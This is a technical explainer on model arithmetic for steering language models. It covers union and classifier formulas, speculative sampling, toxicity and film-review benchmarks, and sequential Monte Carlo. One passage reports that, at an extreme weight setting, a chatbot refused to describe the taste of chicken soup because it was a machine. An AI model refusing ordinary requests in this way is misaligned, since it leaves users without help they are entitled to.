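To illustrate the union, Dekoninck and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat-13b what a UFO is. They used the prompts "You are an alien." and "You are a human." and combined them in three ways:

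- **One prompt for both.** With "You are an alien and a human.", the model answered entirely as an alien with a pet called Gleeb.
- **Sum.** M_alien + M_human gave a mostly human answer, full of "like" and "you know", which guessed that the object might be a bird or a plane.
- **Union.** The combined model greeted the reader as a "fellow human" and then mentioned its fellow beings from "Earth-2294387523498".

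Only the union produced a reply with clear signs of both characters. These are single replies, however, and another reply generated with the same formula could look quite different.

A union can also strengthen an attribute selectively. In the formula 2 union(M_sports, M) − M, tokens that are more likely under the plain model keep their log-probabilities from that model, because 2 log M − log M is log M. Tokens that are more likely with the sports prompt get 2 log M_sports − log M, which is extrapolation at a strength of 2. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked for a 20-word story about love, the union alone produced a story with a sunset over a sports field. The stronger formula produced one that compared love to a slam dunk.

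### Subtracting only where it is needed

The union's main use in the paper is to remove an attribute. An ordinary subtraction lowers the tokens that the toxic prompt favours, but it also raises every token that the toxic prompt makes less likely, including nonsense. Dekoninck and colleagues replace it with:

M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M)

The weights add up to 0.04, and there are two cases. If M gives a token the higher probability, the union equals log M. The formula becomes (log M − 0.96 log M) / 0.04, which is log M again, so the token keeps its plain log-probability. If M_toxic gives it the higher probability, the formula becomes:

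log M − 24 × (log M_toxic − log M)

The token's log-probability therefore falls by 24 times the log-ratio between the two predictions. The softmax then redistributes the probability taken from these tokens to all the others, in proportion to their existing probabilities.

The next table compares this with ordinary subtraction. In this hypothetical example, a prompt for negative reviews changes the plain film model's probabilities from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45.

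| Formula | "wonderful" | "fine" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| M − 0.6 M_negative | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| M − 0.96 M_negative | above 0.999 | 0.000002 | nearly 0 |
| M − 0.96 union(M_negative, M) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.00003 |

At a weight of 0.96, ordinary subtraction makes "wonderful" almost certain, only because the negative prompt had halved its probability. The union nearly eliminates "awful" and keeps the other two words at their original ratio of two to five. This is why the union can work at weights where ordinary subtraction would ruin the text. The union did better than PREADD in the paper's toxicity tests.

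The union has its own weakness, because a factor of 24 magnifies very small differences. A word that is just 3 per cent more likely under the toxic prompt loses half its probability relative to the unaffected words, and one that is 10 per cent more likely loses nine tenths. At a weight of 0.99, a word that is 10 per cent more likely keeps only about 1/12,500 of its relative probability. Many harmless words probably become slightly more likely after a toxic prompt, for example because they suit informal text, and the formula suppresses these along with the insults.

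Dekoninck and colleagues warn that people can also use their method to increase undesirable content.

### Adding a classifier

A classifier rates a whole text and doesn't predict the next token, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Dekoninck and colleagues first turn its scores into a distribution. For each possible next token, the classifier rates the text so far plus that token, and rescaling these scores so that they add up to 1 gives a distribution Q_C. The classifier term in the optimisation problem is then:

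λ × [KL(P‖Q_C) − KL(P‖U)]

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Subtracting the divergence term for U cancels the log P parts and leaves the average of −log C(x) under P, plus a constant. Minimising the result therefore favours tokens that the classifier scores highly. When this is combined with a language model M, each token's probability is proportional to M(x) × C(x)^λ. Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the Bayes' rule formula from classifier guidance.

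The two parts of the classifier term have weights of λ and −λ, so the term adds nothing to the total weight. A valid formula therefore cannot consist of a classifier alone and needs a language model to supply the predictions. This makes sense because most classifiers do not judge fluency. When Dekoninck and colleagues raised the weight of a classifier for educational text to 12, the output occasionally contained non-existent words.

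Division by the total also affects the classifier. In one toxicity formula, M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M) + 0.04 C, the classifier's weight and the total are both 0.04, so the classifier's score enters with an exponent of 1. The group's other toxicity formulas pair 0.99 with 0.01 and 0.9 with 0.1, which gives the same exponent.

To save time, Dekoninck and colleagues run the classifier only on the most likely tokens (50 in the examples in their code repository, *language model arithmetic*). A token outside the top 50 therefore cannot benefit from the classifier, even if it would be an excellent choice. This matters little at moderate strengths, since such tokens are rarely chosen anyway.

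Classifiers are useful for attributes that are hard to describe in a prompt. For example, Dekoninck and colleagues subtracted a detector of AI-written text, with a weight of four, from GPT-2 XL to make its output look more human. The output included a casual remark about watching a lot of television. At this weight, a token that raises the detector's score from 0.5 to 0.6 loses about half its probability relative to a token that leaves the score unchanged.

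### A fairy tale in four steps

The paper's main example combines all these parts. Dekoninck and colleagues asked for a one-sentence fairy tale and built up a formula from three prompts and a classifier for formal text. The prompts were "You are a child.", "You are an adult." and "You are a person who is always talking about magic."

1. M_child produced a tale of a brave princess who rode a unicorn and outwitted a dragon. The tone was suitable for a child, but the sentence did not sound like a child's.
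2. M_child − 0.6 M_adult produced a "sparkly rainbow unicorn that pooped ice cream".
3. Adding C_formal replaced this with a baby unicorn named Sparkles, with a shimmering mane.
4. Adding 2 union(M_child, M_magic) produced a magical kingdom with unicorns, dragons and a princess who could make ice cream appear from nowhere.

The table shows the weight of each part after division by the total.

| Step | M_child | M_adult | C_formal | union(M_child, M_magic) |
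|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | – | – |
| 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | – |
| 4 | 0.42 | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The last step adds magic and raises the total from 0.4 to 2.4. This also cuts the push away from adult language and the influence of the formality classifier to a sixth of what they were. Adding a term without weakening the others requires keeping the total constant, for example by subtracting the plain model with the same weight.

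### Running several terms with fewer model calls

Dekoninck and colleagues use speculative sampling to reduce the number of model runs per token. Two groups had independently developed the technique to speed up single models: Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

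The technique works because a large model often spends most of its time reading its parameters from memory rather than calculating. It can therefore score several tokens drafted by a small model in about the time it takes to produce one. Chen and colleagues paired DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which needed 14.1 milliseconds per token, with a 4-billion-parameter draft model that needed 1.8. Together, the models wrote summaries about twice as fast as Chinchilla alone and code about 2.5 times as fast, with similar benchmark scores.

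An acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same distribution as the large model's, apart from rounding. The software divides the large model's probability for a drafted token by the draft model's and accepts the token with that probability, or always if the ratio is above 1. When it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did, in proportion to the difference.

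Suppose the plain film model drafts the next word for the formula 2 M_positive − M. The draft probabilities are 0.2 for "wonderful", 0.5 for "fine" and 0.3 for "awful", and the target probabilities are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The software always accepts "wonderful", accepts "fine" with a probability of 0.20/0.5 = 0.4, and accepts "awful" with a probability of about 0.02/0.3 = 0.07. "Fine" therefore appears with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which matches its target. The software rejects the draft word with a total probability of 0.58 and always replaces it with "wonderful", the only word whose target probability is higher than its draft probability. "Wonderful" therefore appears with a probability of 0.2 + 0.58 = 0.78, which also matches its target.

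Model arithmetic needs no separate draft model, because the part of the formula that the software has already computed can act as the draft for the full formula. For M + 0.5 M_happy, the plain model writes a few tokens, and a single run under the happy prompt then scores them all. With more terms, the software applies the acceptance rule in stages, checking a token from M against M plus one term, then the result against M plus two terms, and so on. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that the final token follows the distribution of the complete formula.

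Each term has a speculative factor, the number of tokens that the software waits for before it computes the term. At least one term must have a factor of 1, because something has to write the draft. Classifier terms also need a factor of 1, so they gain nothing from the technique. To choose the other factors, the group measured how often the software accepted tokens in ten sample texts. For two terms, the expected cost per token is:

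(C2 + s × C1) / (1 + a + a² + … + a^(s−1))

C1 is the compute used by one run of the drafting term, C2 is the compute used by one run of the delayed term, s is the speculative factor and a is the acceptance rate. A larger s lets each run of the delayed term cover more tokens, but wastes more work when the software rejects an early token.

Dekoninck and colleagues timed several formulas with Llama-2-13b-Chat on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

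| Formula | Calls per token, ordinary | Calls per token, speculative | Time per token, ordinary | Time per token, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.00 | 0.80 | 24.9 ms | 22.8 ms |
| M + 0.5 M_formal | 2.00 | 1.03 | 48.4 ms | 30.4 ms |
| M + 0.5 M_angry | 2.00 | 1.12 | 49.3 ms | 33.0 ms |
| M + 0.2 M_formal + 0.5 M_happy + 0.05 M_sports | 4.00 | 1.32 | 97.0 ms | 43.3 ms |
| M + M_formal + 0.1 M_angry + 0.4 M_sports | 4.00 | 1.44 | 97.0 ms | 46.1 ms |

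For the last formula, the number of calls fell by 64 per cent and the time by 52 per cent. The time fell less because scoring several tokens in one run takes somewhat longer than scoring one. Part of the saving in every row comes from an additional drafting aid, a simple autocompletion model that guesses the next token from the previous one, which is why even the plain model needed fewer than one call per token.

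Dekoninck and colleagues describe the overhead of a formula as marginal, which fits the number of model calls better than the running time. The four-term formula still took 46.1 milliseconds per token, 85 per cent longer than the plain model without speculation.

### Why stronger steering costs more

The acceptance rate equals the overlap between the draft and the target, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for every token. For the film example at a strength of 2, the overlap is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.42. A higher strength moves the target further from the plain model, so the overlap shrinks and the software rejects more tokens.

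The next table applies the compute formula to the film example, assuming that all runs take the same amount of compute and that the acceptance rate stays constant throughout the text.

| Strength | Acceptance rate | Best speculative factor | Calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 3 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1 | 2.00 |

From a strength of 2, speculation no longer helps here, and the formula needs two full runs per token. The film example consists only of the one word that decides the sentiment. Real text usually needs fewer runs per token, because a prompt for happiness probably changes the prediction very little at most other positions. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that speculation helped less on real text as they raised λ from 0.1 to 1 in the formula M + λ M_a. Divided by the total weight, 1 + λ, these values correspond to strengths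 of only 0.09 to 0.5, so their measurements do not show how much computation extrapolation needs.

They attribute the trend to the growing KL divergence between the plain model and the formula. But their proof shows that the acceptance rate depends on the overlap, a different quantity. Two distributions can have a large KL divergence because of a few rare tokens and still overlap almost completely. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), predictions of the acceptance rate based on overlap were off by 1.2 to 7.7 per cent under random sampling. Predictions based on KL divergence were off by 3.1 to 22.7 per cent, although they were more accurate on arithmetic problems.

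In *Speculative Ensemble*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared how much speculation speeds up averaging and subtraction. When two models' probabilities are averaged with equal weights, the software accepts at least half of the drafted tokens, because half of the target distribution is the draft itself. Subtraction has no such minimum, since it can remove nearly all the probability from the tokens the draft model rates most likely. In their tests with two models, speculation made averaging 1.34 to 1.62 times as fast as the ordinary method. For contrastive decoding with a subtracted weight of 0.1, the speedup ranged from 1.11 to 2.23 times. The speedup shrank as they raised the weight to 0.5, but speculation remained faster than the ordinary method throughout.

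## Toxic replies and film reviews: combined predictions against prompts and classifiers

Each extra term in a formula requires more computation, so the method is worth using only if it steers better than methods that need less. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on replies to toxic forum messages and on film reviews, comparing their union formula with PREADD, FUDGE and self-debiasing. For the film reviews, they also tested a prompt alone.

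### FUDGE: a classifier for unfinished text

Classifier guidance needs a score for every candidate next token, but an ordinary classifier learns from complete texts and may judge half a sentence badly. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier on unfinished texts. They made a fragment ending at each token of a labelled text and gave every fragment the label of the whole. A positive review of 100 tokens yields 100 training examples, all labelled positive. The classifier learns to estimate from a fragment whether the finished text will have the labelled attribute.

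The system can therefore choose words that prepare for the attribute before it appears. In one test it had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it wrote "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear".

At each step, FUDGE multiplies the main model's probabilities for its 200 most likely tokens by the classifier's scores and rescales the results. This is the Bayes' rule formula for classifier guidance. GPT-2 Medium never completed a Shakespeare couplet with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending on its own, but it succeeded 44 per cent of the time with FUDGE. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45 per cent of the time, because the check rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations.

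FUDGE has no strength setting. Raising the classifier's score to a power would provide one, but Yang and Klein left this out because it departs from Bayes' rule. They control several attributes by adding the log-probabilities from several classifiers. This assumes that the attributes are independent given the text so far, which is roughly true of metre and rhyme but false for attributes that tend to occur together.

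### Self-debiasing: penalising what a bad prompt encourages

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used no classifier. Their method runs the model once on the plain text and once with a sentence in front that announces the unwanted attribute, such as "The following text contains a threat". For each token w, it computes a difference:

Δ(w) = P(w) − P(w | announcement)

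If the difference Δ is zero or positive, the token keeps its plain probability. If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the plain probability by e^(λΔ), where λ is the strength. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

In the earlier film example, a prompt for negative reviews raised the probability of "awful" from 0.3 to 0.45, so Δ for that word is −0.15. At a strength of 10, the method multiplies 0.3 by e^(−1.5), which is about 0.22. After rescaling, "wonderful", "fine" and "awful" have probabilities of about 0.26, 0.65 and 0.09.

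Like the union formula, self-debiasing lowers only the tokens that the unwanted prompt makes more likely. But it uses the difference between the two probabilities, while the union formula uses their ratio, so it has little effect on rare words. Suppose the announcement raises an insult's probability from 0.001 to 0.01. The ratio is ten, but the difference is only 0.009. Before rescaling, self-debiasing at a strength of 10 would therefore cut the insult's probability by just 9 per cent, while PREADD at a strength of −1.5 would cut it by 97 per cent.

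Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. Perspective API rated 61 per cent of the plain model's continuations as toxic, compared with 46 per cent at a steering strength of 10 and 30 per cent at 100. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.4 at the highest strength. On 100 of the prompts, steering roughly halved the share of continuations judged toxic, from 39 to 20 per cent according to human raters and from 69 to 31 per cent according to Perspective API.

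### Replies to 2,000 toxic messages

For their toxicity test, Dekoninck and colleagues randomly chose 2,000 messages with toxicity scores above 0.5 from the "politically incorrect" board of the website 4chan. They presented each message as the first turn of a conversation and let a model write a reply of at most about 32 tokens. The table gives the average Perspective API scores of Llama-2-13b's replies and their perplexity under the plain model.

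| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.288 | 13.46 |
| Self-debiasing, strength 10 | 0.251 | 15.52 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 | 14.71 |
| PREADD, M − 0.6 M_toxic | 0.208 | 12.73 |
| Union, weight 0.96 | 0.201 | 11.08 |
| Union, weight 0.99 | 0.186 | 12.05 |
| Union, weight 0.96, plus classifier | 0.172 | 11.40 |
| Union, weight 0.99, plus classifier | 0.162 | 12.85 |

The union combined with a classifier reduced toxicity by 40 to 44 per cent, about twice as much as FUDGE did. The gap between the union alone and PREADD was much smaller.

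GPT-4 then compared pairs of replies and chose the better one based on toxicity and relevance. It preferred the union at weight 0.96 in 40 per cent of cases and PREADD in 38 per cent, and called the rest a draw. If GPT-4 judged one pair for each of the 2,000 messages, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The union won by more on the other two models, leading by 8 percentage points on Pythia-12b and 9 on MPT-7b. Adding the classifier widened the margin on Llama-2-13b to 43 per cent against 35 per cent.

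The union's replies had a lower perplexity than the plain model's, 11.08 against 13.46. This is good evidence that the steering did not produce nonsense, but it does not mean that the replies were better written, since dull text also has low perplexity.

### Film reviews with the opposite ending

The second test used 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive film reviews from IMDb. Dekoninck and colleagues kept the first 32 tokens of each review, and the model had to continue it with the opposite sentiment in about 64 tokens. This is hard because a review that opens with a complaint would naturally continue with more complaints.

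Here the table does include a prompt-only result. The prompt described a review "with a very positive sentiment and a very positive tone", or the negative equivalent. FUDGE, PREADD and the union all started from the prompted model, so their scores show what each adds to the prompt. For PREADD the formula was M_positive − 0.6 M_negative, with the two prompts swapped to produce negative reviews. These are the results for Llama-2-13b, where a higher score means more of the wanted sentiment.

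| Method | Negative to positive: sentiment | Perplexity | Positive to negative: sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.201 | 13.13 | 0.196 | 12.05 |
| Prompt only | 0.264 | 12.44 | 0.282 | 12.62 |
| Self-debiasing | 0.257 | 13.61 | 0.312 | 14.30 |
| FUDGE | 0.328 | 13.01 | 0.379 | 12.75 |
| PREADD | 0.398 | 12.94 | 0.454 | 13.97 |
| Union | 0.393 | 10.17 | 0.469 | 13.15 |
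| Union plus classifier | 0.466 | 10.40 | 0.524 | 13.31 |

The prompt alone raised positive sentiment by 0.06, and the best formula raised it by 0.27. The prompt had almost no effect on the other two models, raising the score from 0.210 to 0.221 on Pythia-12b and from 0.204 to 0.227 on MPT-7b. The union with a classifier reached 0.416 on Pythia-12b and 0.452 on MPT-7b.

### How far the rankings hold

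Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the union significantly outperforms all earlier methods, but their results support a narrower conclusion. The next table compares the union at weight 0.96 with PREADD for all nine combinations of task and model, listing the union's score first. Lower scores are better for toxicity, and higher scores are better for sentiment.

| Task | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
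|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.201 / 0.208 | 0.170 / 0.183 | 0.193 / 0.190 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.393 / 0.398 | 0.337 / 0.353 | 0.375 / 0.322 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.469 / 0.454 | 0.471 / 0.507 | 0.422 / 0.421 |

The union steered better in five cases and PREADD in four. But the union's text had lower perplexity in all nine, sometimes by a wide margin, as in the toxicity test on Pythia-12b (22.9 against 32.4 for PREADD). GPT-4 also chose the union's text more often in all nine, by 1 to 10 percentage points. The union's main advantage over PREADD is therefore that it damages the text less for about the same amount of steering.

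Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later repeated both tests in *Palette of Language Models*, with Llama-2-7b in place of the 13-billion-parameter model, and found the same pattern. The union again reduced toxicity more than PREADD on the Llama model (0.199 against 0.215), but slightly less on Pythia-12b (0.179 against 0.176) and MPT-7b (0.204 against 0.200). Its perplexity was again lower on all three. Yang and colleagues' own formula, which also included prompts for positive sentiment and fluency, reduced toxicity to 0.159 on Llama-2-7b, but was less effective than both older formulas on the other two models.

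The classifier does better when the main model is small. On the smallest GPT-2, FUDGE reduced toxicity from 0.30 to 0.27, while PREADD and the union reached only 0.28. On GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, the union did better, with 0.26 against 0.28. Dekoninck and colleagues explain that the smallest model does not interpret the toxic prompt well enough for the subtraction to remove the right words. Schick and colleagues had found that larger models answered more accurately when asked whether a text was toxic, threatening or otherwise offensive. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT-2 XL was right 73 per cent of the time, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model 87 per cent. A trained classifier does not depend on the main model's understanding, and adding one to the union gave the lowest toxicity on all four GPT-2 models.

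The comparison puts self-debiasing at a disadvantage, because Dekoninck and colleagues ran it only at a strength of 10, the mildest of the three settings Schick and colleagues reported. On GPT-2 XL, self-debiasing raised toxicity slightly, from 0.31 to 0.33, although Schick and colleagues had seen a clear drop with the same model and strength. They had suppressed six attributes at once and used beam search, which keeps only the most likely continuations. Both choices probably helped, since self-debiasing acts mainly on likely words. A fairer test would run every method at several strengths and compare toxicity at equal perplexity.

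The scoring may also favour the formulas with a toxicity classifier. Dekoninck and colleagues trained that classifier on comments published by Jigsaw, which also makes the scoring tool, Perspective API, so the two may share some biases. The film test avoids this problem because its steering classifier was trained on IMDb reviews and its scoring classifier on tweets. The combined formula still scored best there.

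### The missing prompt-only result for toxicity

Dekoninck and colleagues wrote a prompt for non-toxic conversation, but their toxicity table doesn't include its results. Pei and colleagues had included such a prompt in a similar test of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, using 1,000 random prompts and 1,000 highly toxic ones. They also measured gender bias in sentences about 40 occupations by how far, on average, the probability of a female pronoun was from 0.5. Lower is better in every column.

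| Method | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.152 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| Prompt against the attribute | 0.200 | 0.441 | 0.254 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.201 |
| PREADD | 0.134 | 0.299 | 0.157 |

Prompting the model to avoid toxicity or stereotypes made results worse on all three measures. A prompt saying that the text would not be toxic raised toxicity by about a third on random prompts, and the prompt against stereotypes made the pronouns more stereotyped. PREADD used almost the same wording without the negation, subtracted its effect, and did better than the plain model on all three measures. Human raters confirmed the main result, judging 44 per cent of PREADD's continuations of toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 56 per cent of the plain model's.

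Negation seems to be the problem, because prompting for an attribute worked on the same model. In a film-review test like the one at ETH, a prompt for positive sentiment raised the share of successful continuations from 14 to 37 per cent. FUDGE reached 55 per cent and PREADD 62 per cent, although PREADD also had the highest perplexity, at 67 compared with 50 for the plain model.

Schick and colleagues suggest that people usually introduce a text with "The following text is not racist" because it could seem racist or has something to do with racism. A model that has learned to continue documents will therefore move towards the subject that the prompt was supposed to exclude.

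### Turning one attribute up and down

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested whether the weights give fine control over an attribute. They used Llama-2-13b-Chat, which does have instruction training, and 1,000 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They built two formulas:

F1 = λ1 M_happy + λ2 M_simple + λ3 union(M_helpful, M_sports) + (1 − λ3) M_helpful

F2 = M_helpful + λ4 union(M_helpful, M_formal) + λ5 C_educational + λ6 M_simple

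The researchers changed one weight at a time and left the others at 1. They used classifiers to measure the corresponding attribute, except for simplicity, which they calculated from the average word length.

Each attribute increased smoothly with its weight, and most of the curves were nearly straight. The highest perplexity was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the five prompted models. Fluency dropped noticeably only with the educational classifier at its highest weights.

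Sports, by contrast, rose sharply at high weights and exceeded the level that the sports prompt reached alone. This happened because only the sports term has a counterweight, (1 − λ3) M_helpful, which becomes negative when λ3 is above 1, so the formula extrapolates. The terms for happiness and simplicity have none, so these attributes cannot exceed the levels their prompts reach. For them, the formula's main benefit over the prompt is that it can also produce intermediate levels.

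Each curve tracks only the attribute that the researchers varied, so the experiment does not show whether happier replies were also less formal, or whether simpler ones were less accurate. The other weights stay at 1, but their influence still changes. If the weight for simplicity in F1 drops from 1 to −1, the total falls from 3 to 1, so the happy prompt's effective weight triples.

Sample replies to the request "Describe the taste of chicken soup" suggest that other traits did change. Dekoninck and colleagues set the weight for simplicity to −1 only to get longer words, but with both formulas the model declined to describe the taste, on the grounds that it was a machine. When they set the weight for formality to −1, the reply was ecstatic as well as informal, and began "OH YEAH!" These are single replies at extreme settings, so they don't show how common such changes were. A second classifier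 run on the same 1,000 replies could have measured this.

### Tests with newer models

More recently, An and colleagues compared prompting with SWAI, which raises the logits of words typical of the target style. Besides politeness and reading level, they tested toxic and non-toxic continuations. When the target was toxic text, prompting produced it 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for SWAI.

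The overall accuracies, 50 per cent for prompting and 78 per cent for SWAI, are less comparable than they look. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if half of the targets were toxic in the prompting test and about a third in the SWAI test. A model that never wrote anything toxic would score 50 per cent on the first test and 65 per cent on the second.

The evidence on reading level is stronger. A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-4o gave SWAI similar overall accuracy scores, at 85.2 and 84.5 per cent. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 63 to 78 per cent of the texts, depending on the level, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

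An and colleagues also found that a stronger bias does not always give more control. Adding 1.0 to the logits of the favoured words gave the intended reading level 65 per cent of the time, and adding 1.5 raised this to 85 per cent. Accuracy fell again at 2.0 and 2.5 because the bias began to override the model's predictions of which words fit the context. So although the curves from ETH are smooth, an attribute may not keep increasing outside the range tested.

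### When a prompt is enough

OPT-6.7B and the three models in the ETH toxicity and film tests had no instruction training, like the Llama models in SWAI's tests. Such a model continues a prompt as if it were the beginning of a document. A chatbot is also trained on requests and suitable replies, so it is much more likely to treat the prompt as an instruction. The large gaps between prompting and the formulas in these tests may therefore shrink or disappear on a current chatbot.

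A prompt needs the fewest resources and is the sensible first choice when the user wants a familiar attribute, can name it directly, and does not need an exact amount of it. A weight is better when the amount matters, because the user can adjust it in small steps after testing what it does. This is useful for an experiment that measures how a model's behaviour changes with the strength of an attribute, or for a product that needs the same moderate tone in every reply.

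Achieving a stronger effect than prompting is a less certain advantage. Dekoninck and colleagues compared their sports formula with a single prompt, which asked for answers "related to sports". A prompt that demanded a sports metaphor in every sentence might have matched the formula with far less computation.

Negation is also less of a problem for chatbots where their developers have trained for it. Pei and colleagues note that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to refuse to continue toxic prompts. A refusal avoids the insult but leaves the text unfinished, whereas PREADD continued the text and sometimes shifted its topic. For exclusions that no developer has trained for, such as a story without cats, subtraction has a practical advantage because the word "cats" appears only in the prompt of the subtracted run, not in the main prompt.

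## Physicists who are also authors: token-by-token combination misses the target

Every system described so far combines predictions and rescales the results one token at a time. But a language model also gives every complete text a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A system could instead multiply two models' probabilities for whole texts and rescale only once, over all possible texts. The two procedures usually give different results, even with the same formula.

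### Why rescaling at each step changes the result

Suppose the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" have only three possible completions: "a scientist", "a novelist" and "Carl Sagan". Under both prompts, the first word is "a" with probability 0.6 and "Carl" with probability 0.4, and "Sagan" always follows "Carl". After "a", the physicist prompt gives "scientist" a probability of 0.9 and "novelist" 0.1, and the author prompt reverses these probabilities.

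| Completion | Physicist prompt | Author prompt | Whole-text product | Token-by-token product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Carl Sagan" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| "a scientist" | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| "a novelist" | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

"Carl Sagan" is the only completion that is likely under both prompts, so it has the highest probability when we multiply the probabilities of whole texts. If we multiply token by token instead, the text starts with "a" 69 per cent of the time, because that word is the more likely start under both prompts. The prompts differ only on the next word. The products for "scientist" and "novelist" are both 0.09, and their low total of 0.18 reflects this mismatch, but rescaling raises each to 0.5 and removes that information.

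The difference comes from the sums that the software discards when it rescales. The sum is 0.18 after "a" and 1 after "Carl". Multiplying each text's token-by-token probability by the matching sum and rescaling again gives 0.71 for "Carl Sagan", the same as the whole-text product. The first word's sum, 0.52, makes no difference because all three texts share it.

The same problem occurs when a formula multiplies a single model by itself. Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature is not the same as raising whole-text probabilities to a power. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.4 and one possible continuation, and another has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. Squaring token by token favours the second word, by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring whole texts favours the first, by 0.16 to 0.12, because the second word's three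 texts each have a probability of only 0.2. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short proof that the two methods agree only if the discarded sums multiply to the same number for every text.

Token-by-token sampling can be exact, but this requires scoring each partial text by the average score of its possible endings, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. FUDGE's classifier estimates this average for an attribute, so a perfect classifier would remove the error, but multiplying the predictions from two prompts provides no such estimate.

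### Scoring 200 completions in two ways

Chan and colleagues tested the physicist and author prompts on GPT-2, adapting an experiment from *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew et al., 2023). They wanted completions likely under both prompts, such as the names of physicists who also write books. A search based on the token-by-token product produced 200 completions, each ending in a full stop. They then calculated each completion's probability under the token-by-token product and under the whole-text product, rescaling the latter over the 200 completions.

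The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Words such as "a" and "my" are likely first words after either prompt, so the product gives them high probability at the first step even when they lead to texts that are unlikely as a whole.

As a check, the researchers also scored the completions under a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these new scores. The token-by-token scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is not statistically different from zero.

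The experiment probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The search selected completions with high token-by-token scores, so those scores may vary less than they would in a random sample, which would lower the correlation. The experiment also used only one pair of prompts and a small model from 2019. But the error of token-by-token combination is in the direction expected from the two-word example.

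### Sequential Monte Carlo

Nobody can calculate the whole-text product for every possible text, since there are infinitely many. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates it by writing several texts in parallel and keeping track of the discarded sums. Each partial text is called a particle and has a weight. The method starts with a set number of empty particles with equal weights and repeats three steps:

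1. **Extend.** The software adds one token to each particle, drawing it from the ordinary token-by-token combination.
2. **Reweight.** It multiplies each particle's weight by the sum it discarded when it rescaled the probabilities for that token.
3. **Resample.** If the weights have become too uneven, it draws a new set of particles from the old ones, in proportion to their weights. This usually copies heavy particles and drops light ones. All the new particles then receive the same weight.

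When every particle has reached its end, the software picks one at random in proportion to the weights.

With ten particles in the two-word example, about seven begin with "a" and three with "Carl". At the second word, the weight of each "a" particle is multiplied by 0.18, and the weights of the "Carl" particles stay the same. The three "Carl" particles then have 3 / (3 + 7 × 0.18) = 70 per cent of the total weight, close to the correct 71 per cent.

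To decide when to resample, the software calculates the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of particles when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight. Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 90 per cent of the number of particles. In the example, the effective sample size is 5.6 and the threshold would be 9.

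With one particle, the method is the same as token-by-token combination. As the number of particles grows, its output approaches the whole-text product. With few particles, the output depends heavily on chance. With ten, for example, none would begin with "Carl" about one time in 40, and reweighting could not then produce "Carl Sagan".

### Combining models with different vocabularies

When the models have different vocabularies, Chan and colleagues extend the particles one byte at a time instead of one token at a time. There are only 256 possible bytes, and an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte.

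Suppose that after "Carl " a model gives the tokens "Sagan", "Sandburg" and "Marx" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The probability that the next byte is "S" is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. After "Carl Sa", the probability of "g" is 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. The model could also write "Sagan" as "S" followed by "agan", so an exact conversion has to add up the probabilities of every token sequence that spells the same text. There are too many to check, so Chan and colleagues follow only the most promising ones, up to 20 at a time, which makes the byte probabilities approximate.

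### From the minimum to the maximum

Chan and colleagues also compared different ways of combining the whole-text probabilities. They used generalised means, a family of averages with one adjustable number, τ:

(w1 p1^τ + w2 p2^τ)^(1/τ)

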